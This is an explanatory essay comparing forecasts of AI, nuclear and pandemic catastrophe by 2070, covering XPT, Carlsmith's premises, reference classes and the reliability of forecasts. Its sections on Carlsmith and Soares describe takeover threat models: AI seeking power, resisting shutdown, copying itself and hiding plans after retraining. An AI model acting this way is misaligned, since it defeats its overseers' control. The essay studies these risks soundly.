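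| Forecast | By end of 2050 | By end of 2069 (interpolated) | By end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, XPT superforecasters | 0.73% | 1.3% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, XPT AI experts | 5% | 7.7% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe, LEAP experts, slow progress | 1% | 1.4% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe, LEAP experts, rapid progress | 5% | 6.9% | 10% |
| Nuclear catastrophe, XPT superforecasters | 1.83% | 2.7% | 4% |
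| Nuclear catastrophe, XPT nuclear experts | 3.4% | 5.2% | 8% |
| Extinction from AI, XPT superforecasters | 0.03% | 0.16% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI, XPT AI experts | 1.1% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons, XPT superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons, XPT nuclear experts | 0.12% | 0.28% | 0.55% |

The XPT's only forecasts of global catastrophe from pathogens are for 2100. If the risk is constant from 2023 onwards, the superforecasters' forecasts imply a chance of catastrophe by the end of 2069 of about 0.6 percent from natural pathogens and 0.5 percent from engineered ones. The experts' forecasts imply about 0.5 and 1.8 percent.

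The assumption of constant risk may well be wrong for AI, but the chance by 2070 must still lie between the chances by 2050 and by 2100. On the superforecasters' estimates, AI could overtake nuclear weapons as a cause of global catastrophe by 2070 only if, between 2050 and 2100, most of the AI risk came early and most of the nuclear risk came late. The experts' ranges for the two risks overlap much more, so the order of those risks in 2070 is less certain.

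### Ord, Metaculus and RAND

The best-known ranking of existential risks comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics. These are personal estimates, and Ord warned readers not to take them as precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes a passage saying they are meant "to show the right order of magnitude".

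The ranking partly depends on whether existential risk includes permanent losses short of extinction. AI could cause such losses more easily than nuclear war or a pandemic could, so including them should raise the risk estimate for AI the most.

Ord and the XPT superforecasters disagree about how much greater the risk from AI is than the risk from nuclear weapons. Ord's figure for AI is 100 times his nuclear one, while the superforecasters' figure for extinction from AI by 2100 is only about five times theirs for nuclear weapons. Hadshar writes that they agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risks, though not on their absolute size, but this is true only of the ratio between nuclear and natural risks.

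Ord reconsidered the risks in *The Precipice Revisited* in 2024 but gave no new numbers. He thought the nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine, a collapse in funding for arms control work and the likely end of the last major treaty between Russia and the United States, due to expire in February 2026. He had rated the risk from nuclear war low partly because there was no known way for existing arsenals to cause extinction, and larger arsenals would weaken that argument. He thought the climate risk had fallen because the worst paths for emissions and warming now looked less likely.

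Ord saw some changes that lowered the risk from AI and others that raised it. Language models learn a great deal about human values from text, and governments had begun to take the risk seriously. But competition between the largest technology companies made it harder for any laboratory to slow down.

In Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series*, a set of linked questions on Metaculus, 368 forecasters in about September 2024 gave a 35 percent chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe happened. This is close to the 30 percent share that LEAP's experts later gave AI in the slow case. The Metaculus forecasters also shared the view that an AI catastrophe would be unusually likely to kill almost everyone. They gave it a 65 percent chance of reducing the population by at least 95 percent, compared with 8 percent for a biological catastrophe. A 95 percent reduction would still leave up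 to 415 million people alive, far more than the XPT's limit of 5,000 for extinction.

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six hazards over the next 30 years but deliberately does not rank them by probability. RAND, a policy research organisation, produced it for the US government under a law that Congress passed in 2022. The researchers argue that the evidence is too uneven for a fair comparison. Geologists can estimate that the largest volcanic eruptions happen about once every 15,000 years, but published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80 percent. For AI, there is little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling.

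Willis and colleagues made one firm judgement about timing, finding "no compelling evidence" that AI could take control from humanity within 30 years, or by about 2054. They cited only two works for this, one on AI consciousness and the other on whether language models' abilities appear suddenly. Neither topic settles whether people could lose control of AI systems, and the judgement predates two years of rapid progress. The argument for separating strong from weak evidence doesn't depend on this judgement.

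### Counting one disaster twice

Willis and colleagues treat AI mainly as a risk that makes other dangers worse, because it has no physical force of its own. Michael Vermeer, another RAND researcher, takes a similar approach in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change for ways AI could cause extinction. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* also shows the overlap between AI and other risks, with one chapter on weapons of mass destruction and another on AI in military decision-making.

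A nuclear war that began with a false alarm from an AI system would be both a nuclear and an AI catastrophe, and counting it as only one of these can change which risk ranks higher. Suppose nuclear weapons have a 4 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe and AI has a 3 percent chance, but 2 percentage points of each are the same event, a nuclear war caused by AI. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 4 + 3 − 2 = 5 percent. If the shared 2 points count only as AI risk, AI ranks higher, at 3 percent against 2 percent for nuclear weapons. If they count only as nuclear risk, nuclear weapons rank higher, at 4 percent against 1 percent for AI.

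If catastrophes involving both AI and nuclear weapons count under each, AI's share of the total risk is 60 percent and nuclear weapons' share is 80 percent. Because such shares can add up to more than 100 percent, nuclear war and pandemics could together account for more than a third of the risk even if AI's share is 67 percent, as LEAP reports.

A more useful measure is how much smaller the risk would be without AI. If AI raises the chance of a nuclear catastrophe from 4 to 5 percent, it adds one percentage point. A loose definition could count all 5 points as AI risk, because every nuclear power may be using AI in its warning systems by 2070.

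The ranking matters less for some policies. Vermeer argues that fewer nuclear weapons and better pandemic surveillance would reduce the chance of extinction whether or not AI was involved.

### Could AI make the other risks smaller?

AI could also reduce other risks. Willis and colleagues use the term "net risk" for the risk that remains after subtracting a technology's benefits and the effect of any safeguards. They think AI could help people detect and respond to pandemics, asteroids and climate change, and could catch some human errors. Some XPT forecasters argued that AI might improve security as well as weaken it, and might help researchers make AI itself safer.

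AI could speed up progress in biology, which could bring better treatments but also create new dangers more quickly than people can prepare for them. Ord notes that scientists had determined the structures of about 50,000 proteins when he wrote *The Precipice*, and that DeepMind's AlphaFold system has since predicted 200 million. Some of the most promising defences don't require advanced AI. Ord is especially hopeful about genetic sequencing that can detect unknown pathogens in waste water, and about air filters and ultraviolet light that can stop them from spreading indoors.

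The XPT superforecasters put the risk of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 9.05 percent, with about 6.9 percentage points coming from causes other than AI. By these forecasts, AI would have to reduce those other risks by roughly 31 percent to offset the 2.13 points it adds. That is a large reduction, but not an impossible one over most of a century.

The 2026 LEAP forecasts are much less favourable to rapid AI progress. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10 percent if progress is rapid and 2 percent if it is slow. If that 2 percent is 30 percent of the total risk in the slow case, the total is about 7 percent, which leaves about 5 points for everything except AI. Eliminating all the other risks would therefore not offset the 8 points that rapid progress adds. In the rapid case, the experts' median for all causes is 15 percent, which again leaves 5 points for causes other than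 AI. The experts therefore don't seem to expect rapid AI progress to reduce other risks much, although this is only suggestive because the figures are derived from medians.

The balance between the risk AI adds and the risk it could remove is more favorable at the million-death threshold, because wars and pandemics of that size are much more common than deadlier ones. On Samotsvety's figures for one decade, AI would roughly offset its own 10 percent risk if it reduced the risks of war and pandemics by a little over a fifth each, ignoring the overlap between them. Faster vaccine development could plausibly achieve that reduction for pandemics. The quickest vaccine before COVID-19 took ten years to develop, according to Ord, while several COVID-19 vaccines were ready within a year of the outbreak.

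## Would a trillion-dollar AI disaster lead to human extinction?

The world could recover from a trillion-dollar AI disaster, or the disaster could be an early stage of people permanently losing control of AI. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated how likely each step toward that loss of control is by 2070. The estimates imply that if power-seeking AI systems did a trillion dollars of damage, the chance of an existential catastrophe would be 38 percent. Estimates from a group of superforecasters imply 2 percent. An existential catastrophe could leave most people alive, so the chance of extinction may be well below either number.

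### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. They also understand the world well enough to predict what would happen if they gained more computing power or stopped people from switching them off. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, makes plans but does not qualify, because its model of the world covers only the board.

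Such a system could be dangerous without hating people, because money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any objective. A system with the wrong objective could therefore have a reason to seek them and to resist anyone who tried to stop it. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear meltdown, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up.

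Superforecasters at the company Good Judgment later estimated the same probabilities, under a $231,000 contract from Open Philanthropy. Twenty-one of them first answered alone in September 2022. They then debated the questions as a team, other superforecasters joined in, and the group gave final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith compared the medians with the original figures in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

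Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true. Each running total is the product of the probabilities up to that point, which is the chance that all of those premises come true by 2070.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Running total | Superforecasters, 2023 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
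| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that seek it but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some systems in use seek power and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
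| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The trillion dollars is in 2021 prices and covers the damage from all such systems combined, so many smaller incidents could add up to it. The premise leaves out misuse, ordinary software failures and wars that AI helps to start, all of which could count towards the 2070 question. The chance of a trillion-dollar AI disaster of any kind should therefore be higher than the 10 to 13.5 percent in the table.

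### Where the two forecasts part

Carlsmith and the superforecasters give nearly the same probability of a trillion-dollar AI disaster, but their final estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe differ by a factor of about 25. Almost all of that difference comes from the last two premises. Carlsmith's figures imply a 38 percent chance of existential catastrophe after a trillion-dollar disaster (0.40 × 0.95), while the superforecasters' figures imply a 2 percent chance (0.05 × 0.40).

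The estimates for the trillion-dollar event agree partly by coincidence, because two differences nearly cancel out. The superforecasters thought it twice as likely (42 percent against 21 percent) that people would have strong reasons to build these systems and great difficulty making them safe, but they were much more confident that people would then prevent the worst damage.

The comparison also depends on which of Carlsmith's estimates is used. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent, without giving new figures for the premises. If the 38 percent stayed the same, the chance of a trillion dollars of damage would have to be above 26 percent, well above the superforecasters' 10 percent. If Carlsmith had instead become more pessimistic about what happens after the damage, Carlsmith and the superforecasters could still agree on how likely the damage is.

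Multiplying medians also obscures how individual superforecasters answered. In September 2022, 20 of the 21 gave figures for all of the first four premises. The product of the median figures for each premise is about 9 percent, but multiplying each person's figures first gives a median of 3 percent. The mean of those individual results is 9 percent, mainly because one forecaster's figures imply 81 percent. A typical superforecaster may therefore have thought a trillion-dollar disaster considerably less likely than the table suggests.

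Nine of the researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave exact figures for all six premises. Their median chance of a trillion dollars of damage was also 9 percent, with individual results ranging from almost zero to 47 percent. Their median chance that this damage would lead to existential catastrophe was 45 percent, with a range of 0.5 to 93 percent. That median is much closer to Carlsmith's figure than to the superforecasters'.

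### From a trillion dollars to a permanent loss of control

Carlsmith gives the later steps a high probability because of what must already have gone wrong for AI systems to do this much damage. Developers will have failed to make the systems safe and used them anyway, and governments will probably have responded too weakly to earlier, smaller incidents. The systems may have copied themselves onto many computers, and some developers will still want the profit or military advantage they bring. Carlsmith thinks the world might still recover, but that its prospects would look "dire".

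There is also a good case for the lower figure, much of it in Carlsmith's report. A trillion dollars is only a few days of world output, so doing that much damage is far easier than taking power from everyone. That might require huge amounts of computing power, money, factories and human workers, and large projects are hard to hide. An AI system that outperforms any single person may still lose to a government or company with its own AI systems. People would also have strong reasons to fight back, and rival AI systems might not cooperate.

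Some of the disagreement is about values. People who lose power to AI systems might not consider it a catastrophe if those systems create a good future. One reviewer suspected that the systems' values would be only slightly wrong, and perhaps better than people's. Carlsmith is less willing to defer to the superforecasters on whether losing power would be a catastrophe, because he sees that as largely an ethical question. If they had answered 95 percent instead of 40, their overall estimate would have risen only to 0.5 percent. The larger disagreement is over whether AI systems could take power at all.

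Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat after seeing the superforecasters' results. He did not find their written arguments very persuasive, and their record is less proven on questions about the distant future. Still, he reasoned that if higher numbers from them would have raised his estimate, lower ones should reduce it.

It is hard to tell whether superforecasters give low estimates because they forecast well or because they were already sceptical. For a joint project in 2023, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. McCaslin and colleagues' study has the same problem, since every participant was either a worried expert or a relatively sceptical superforecaster.

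### Do six premises make the answer too low?

A long chain of premises can produce a low probability even when each step seems likely. Six premises give a combined probability of 26 percent if each is assigned 80 percent, and 74 percent if each is assigned 95 percent. Many people hesitate to assign 95 percent because it sounds overconfident, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

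Part of the problem is that people don't adjust their estimates enough as they move through a chain of conditional questions. In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver argued that Donald Trump would have to survive six stages to win the Republican nomination. With an even chance at each stage, his overall chance was below 2 percent. But a candidate who had survived the first three would probably have been strong enough to survive the rest. Similarly, if AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, it is probably hard to control and governments are probably responding badly. A forecaster who answers the later questions with today's world in mind will underestimate the risk.

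The AI safety researcher Nate Soares made this complaint in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He used a version of the argument with only three premises and gave them probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, for a combined probability of 77 percent. He suspected that even this was too low, for the same reason.

But the number of premises can't explain most of the gap between 5 and 77 percent. Carlsmith's figures for the same three-premise version were 65, 35 and 20 percent, which also come to about 5 percent. This is a weak test, because Carlsmith had already settled on the longer version and tried to keep the two consistent. Still, it shows that Carlsmith and Soares disagree about AI and not only about arithmetic. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, well below Soares's estimate.

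Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether multiplying the premises gave a different answer from estimating the overall risk directly. In May 2023 their median direct estimate was 1 percent, five times the 0.2 percent in the table. That fits the objection, and using the direct estimate would raise the chance that a trillion-dollar disaster leads to catastrophe from 2 to about 10 percent. But in September 2022 the direct estimate was lower, with a median of 0.3 percent, while the medians for the six premises multiplied to 0.9 percent. The gap between the two sets of medians is therefore poor evidence of bias. Individual answers are better evidence. One superforecaster gave six figures that multiply to 0.4 percent but put the overall risk at 15 percent.

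Another objection is that the premises leave out some routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith agrees and treats the total as a lower bound. A laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release one by accident. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The total would still cover only AI systems that seek power, not catastrophes in which people use AI to harm or dominate others.

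The number of developers matters too. Suppose 20 developers could build such a system and each has a 5 percent chance of releasing one that seeks power. If those chances are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one developer does. A forecaster who considers only a single careful company could easily miss this. In practice the chances are not independent, because a safety method that works for one developer may work for others, and a shared flaw could affect every system.

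Critics of the multiple-stage objection reply that some events do require many things to happen. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* quotes the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who sees the argument's many controversial steps as a reason for doubt. Carlsmith points out that an argument with few premises can hide steps that a longer one would state. A forecaster who directly estimates the probability of the final outcome avoids multiplying the probabilities of each stage, but may overlook a necessary condition.

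The objection applies less to the trillion-dollar estimate than to the existential catastrophe estimate, because the trillion-dollar estimate multiplies the probabilities of four premises instead of six. Any downward bias probably affects both estimates, but the existential catastrophe estimate more.

### Comparison with extinct species and past inventions

Forecasters can estimate the risk without a chain of premises by using reference classes, which are sets of past events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI, and counting how often those events ended badly. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected several such classes. The chance they implied of AI causing human extinction by 2070 ranged from 0.01 percent to about 17 percent, and the averages ranged from about 0.03 to 4 percent, depending on how the classes were combined.

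The table shows the classes that bear on extinction. The averages give more weight to the comparisons that Freitas-Groff considered more informative.

| Reference class | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Species that died out because a more capable species appeared | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that people might have expected to end humanity | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Harm from AI systems so far, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
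| Other suggested causes of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

The highest figures come from the effect of humans on other animals, including the large mammals that disappeared soon after people arrived. The comparison is natural because much of the concern about AI is that people will be to AI as other animals are to people, but it is imperfect because developers can test and change an AI system before they release it, and other animals had no such control over humans.

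The figure for inventions depends heavily on a statistical assumption, because no invention has yet caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff used a formula that starts with half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary survival. After n inventions without an extinction, the estimated risk from the next one is

0.5 ÷ (n + 1).

This gives 0.6 percent with 81 harmless inventions and 6.3 percent with seven. The result depends mainly on how many past inventions count as threatening, which is a matter of opinion.

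These estimates are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's because they cover extinction alone, while Carlsmith's total includes other permanent losses. Freitas-Groff's method also covers the first fifty years after superhuman AI arrives, so if it arrives in 2040, only thirty of those years fall before 2070. The top of the range is well over a thousand times the bottom, which is too wide to show whether 0.2 or 5 percent is closer to the truth, though it does suggest that neither figure is absurd.

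Freitas-Groff also estimated the share of humanity's current resources that AI might come to control, and got averages of 16 to 26 percent, much higher than the averages for extinction. Like the superforecasters' figures, these suggest that AI could have very large effects without killing everyone.

### Would a first disaster make the world safer?

A disaster that people survived might lead them to prevent a worse one. Carlsmith expects incidents to bring product recalls, new laws, international agreements and perhaps bans on some kinds of AI. The main precedent is nuclear power, where a few well-known accidents contributed to large cuts in its use in countries such as the United States. The Chernobyl accident cost about $770 billion in 2021 dollars, not far below the trillion-dollar threshold. In reply to Soares, Carlsmith adds that people sometimes react strongly to much smaller incidents,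 such as accidents with self-driving cars.

Soares expects a worse response. He thinks developers who catch an AI system planning to kill people might just retrain it until the plans stop appearing, which could teach it to hide them. He also thinks a company might release a system it knows to be unsafe because a foreign government is about to use a copy of it. Carlsmith thinks an explicit plan to kill everyone would cause much more alarm than Soares suggests, but he finds a race with a foreign government easy to imagine.

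Soares and Carlsmith also disagree about whether a smaller disaster would come first. Soares thinks an AI system's power could jump suddenly. For example, a design for microscopic machines might do no harm when it is 90 percent complete but could kill everyone once finished. If power jumps like this, there may be few disasters large enough to frighten governments but small enough to survive. Carlsmith expects more gradual progress and points out that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet. But he warns that more capable systems will be better at avoiding detection, so incidents could become rarer while the danger grows.

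A first disaster could also weaken the world's defences. An AI system with harmful aims might behave well for years to avoid being shut down. If other AI systems then damaged governments, banks or communications, it might decide that it could succeed. That damage would also leave people with less money and less trust in each other when they needed to cooperate. A trillion-dollar loss spread over thousands of incidents would probably weaken defences less than a single collapse, but it might also cause less alarm.

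A disaster could make the world safer and still give forecasters good reason to raise their estimates of the remaining risk. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, and only the hard case carries any risk. In the hard case, there is a 50 percent chance that a smaller disaster comes first and leads to laws that cut the later risk of catastrophe from 40 to 20 percent. The initial estimate of the overall risk is then 15 percent. If the smaller disaster happens, the estimate rises to 20 percent because people now know that AI is hard to control, even though the new laws have halved the risk.

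Forecasters pay close attention to how governments would respond to an AI disaster. McCaslin and colleagues asked eight superforecasters how much various events would change their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. It scored more than 20 times as high as the best of the popular questions from forecasting websites. Because the question combines the deaths with the failed response, it doesn't show how the superforecasters would react to a disaster that governments handled well.

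On Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), 23 forecasters gave a 75 percent chance that the policy response would be insufficient. That is compatible with the superforecasters' 5 percent chance of a permanent loss of power after a trillion dollars of damage, because governments could fail to prevent a second disaster of the same size and still keep control of AI.

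## How far can these probabilities be trusted?

Nobody has a track record of forecasting AI disasters that kill a million people or cost a trillion dollars, because none has happened. The best evidence of forecasters' accuracy comes from shorter-term questions, and the ones about AI mostly concern how fast it will improve, not how much harm it will do.

### The XPT record so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave in 2022 to the outcomes that occurred.

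| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on these AI questions but worse on climate technology, where they also expected faster change. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times. The experts may have done better on AI simply because they generally expect more change than superforecasters do.

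Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Yet individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

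Extending the current trend is little help with the 2070 question. AI has caused no million-death disasters, so this rule gives a forecast of zero, which would look accurate every year until the first disaster. The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

The errors about AI progress are a reason to think the XPT's risk forecasts were too low, since participants gave higher risks when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. The errors don't show how much too low the forecasts were, because a forecaster who misjudged how soon AI would solve olympiad problems could still be right about how well governments will control it.

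Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions also had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk. Selecting the most accurate participants would therefore favour neither the high nor the low forecasts. More evidence will come in 2030, when the next large group of questions resolves. On one of these, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance, and experts a 9 percent chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists.

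### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

People with high reciprocal scores in the XPT tended to give lower risks, but those scores measure agreement with other forecasters. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed dividing skilled forecasters into two teams and paying each person more for getting closer to the other team's median forecast. Forecasters who expect the other team to look for the best answer should then look for it too.

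Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers works only if they expect others to make an effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. All three could do careful research and answer 500 million. They could also all answer 100 million after a quick search, or zero with no research. In each case, nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. Careful research becomes the only stable outcome if everyone knows that at least one of the three will always do it, and that it leads to the same answer whoever does it.

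The method can also reward people for copying mistakes they expect others to make. In a simple model, a forecaster gives weight α to being right and weight π to matching the others. The best answer to submit is then

(α × own estimate + π × expected average of the others) ÷ (α + π).

Suppose a forecaster thinks a risk is 5 percent, expects other forecasters to average 1 percent, and cares three times as much about matching them as about being right. That forecaster does best by submitting 2 percent. Karger and colleagues would reduce this problem by recruiting people with strong forecasting records, whom nobody would expect to be biased, but no such records exist for AI disasters of this size.

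They also tested the method on 1,284 people, using ten questions about things like the weather and oil prices a few weeks ahead. Participants under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those whose prizes depended on real outcomes, and more accurate than those with no incentive. But the reciprocal-scoring group was trying to match a panel of superforecasters whose own prizes depended on real outcomes, so *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) likens the experiment to proxy scoring, in which a trusted estimate stands in for the truth. On the XPT's long-run questions, neither the forecasters nor the people they were trying to match were scored on real outcomes.

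### Selection and wording

The people who answer a survey may not be typical. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people who work on AI and received 111 responses. A response rate of about 10 percent leaves room for large distortions. Suppose 200 of 1,000 experts are worried about catastrophe, and 20 percent of them reply but only 7.5 percent of the others do. The survey then has 40 worried respondents and 60 others, so worry looks twice as common as it is.

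Survey results also depend on who is invited. Field asked respondents whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with safety research. Field takes this as a sign that better explanations would reduce scepticism, but people who are already worried have more reason to read that research.

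The wording of a question can have a much larger effect. In a test connected with the XPT, the median member of the public gave a 5 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 when the organisers asked for a percentage. When they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million, about 1.5 million times lower. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, acknowledged in an interview that researchers don't know how to obtain good forecasts of low-probability events (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The effect should be smaller for the million-death threshold, because most of those forecasts are above 10 percent, where people find percentages easier to use.

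### Why long-term markets misprice disasters

Prediction markets cannot pay anyone who bets correctly on human extinction, so nobody has a financial reason to buy those shares, and their price falls towards zero however likely traders think extinction is. On a play-money site, some people will buy them anyway to express an opinion, which makes the market more like a survey.

This problem hardly affects the 2070 question, because a disaster that killed a million people would leave almost everyone alive to collect, but the long wait does affect it. A trader who thinks a share priced at 5 units is worth 10 can expect only to double the money by holding it until the end of 2069, while savings at 4 percent interest would grow 5.4-fold over those 43 years. On Manifold the alternative is a quicker bet in another market, but the effect is similar, and a badly wrong price can last for years.

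People who bet on Yes can collect as soon as a disaster happens, while those who bet on No must wait until 2070. This makes Yes more attractive and may have pushed the 44 percent price above traders' own estimates of the probability.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people disagree about AI risk because they have not heard each other's arguments. If so, a long discussion should bring them closer together. Its adversarial collaboration brought together 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

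The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their minds. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

Different expectations for the next few years explain little of the disagreement either. The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. The answer to one of the best was expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. Another informative question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave this a chance of about 1 percent, but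 said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1 percent.

The groups disagreed mostly about the longer run. They gave almost the same chance, 90 and 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

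The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 percent. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Much of their disagreement about risk by 2070 is therefore about timing.

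### The case against extinction probabilities in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on these probabilities. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, or by reasoning from a reliable model, as astronomers do for asteroids. Extinction from AI has no close precedent, and nobody has a reliable model of how technology and governments will develop. Forecasters are therefore left with personal judgement, which varies widely. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower.

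Narayanan and Kapoor show that a forecaster's record, which is often why people trust their judgement, is almost no evidence of how well they estimate very small probabilities. Forecasts are usually graded by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose 100 events each have a true chance of 1 in 10,000. A forecaster who gives each of them 1 percent overstates the risk a hundredfold, but probably none of the events will happen, and the total penalty will then be only 0.01. Giving 50 percent instead of 51 to a single event that does happen adds about the same penalty.

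Researchers have calculated that it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1 percent is less accurate than one who always gives the true probability. They also suspect that most of the errors are overestimates, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it or forecast it. Reciprocal scoring doesn't solve this, and the XPT's published medians may make it worse by giving later forecasters an obvious number to copy.

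Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of nearer and better-defined events, such as AI's effects on jobs, but they object when governments use extinction probabilities to justify costly restrictions on AI.

Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, replies that people who avoid numbers are still forecasting, because a word such as "negligible" is also an estimate, only a vaguer one. Nuclear escalation has no good set of precedents either, yet governments must still judge how likely it is. Changes in a forecast can also be useful. Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and 70 percent on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. However, that question resolved within months, so it is weak evidence about the reliability of forecasts for 2070.

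One of Hickman's examples shows that small probabilities are difficult to use, but also that stating them as numbers can expose a mistake that would be much harder to notice in words. An imaginary sceptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of a major AI-enabled cyberattack at 1 percent, but would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's starting figure.

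A reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises a more serious objection: if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions would probably increase the risk, which is itself a forecast. They place the burden of proof on those who want to limit other people's freedom. That is a principle about government, and someone who rejects it could accept everything they say about forecasting and still support restrictions.

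### Does the objection apply at the million-or-trillion level?

The objection is weaker for smaller disasters. Pandemics, financial crises and cyberattacks have happened before, so forecasters can start from those records and estimate how much AI changes the odds. Loss of control has no such record, so the objection is almost as strong there, even for an event that kills a million people.

Larger probabilities are also easier to test. If 20 independent events each have a 10 percent chance, a forecaster who says 10 percent has about a 96 percent chance of outscoring one who says 40 percent. There will not be 20 separate chances to test forecasts of million-death disasters by 2070, but forecasters can build a record on disasters that kill 50 or 1,000 people.

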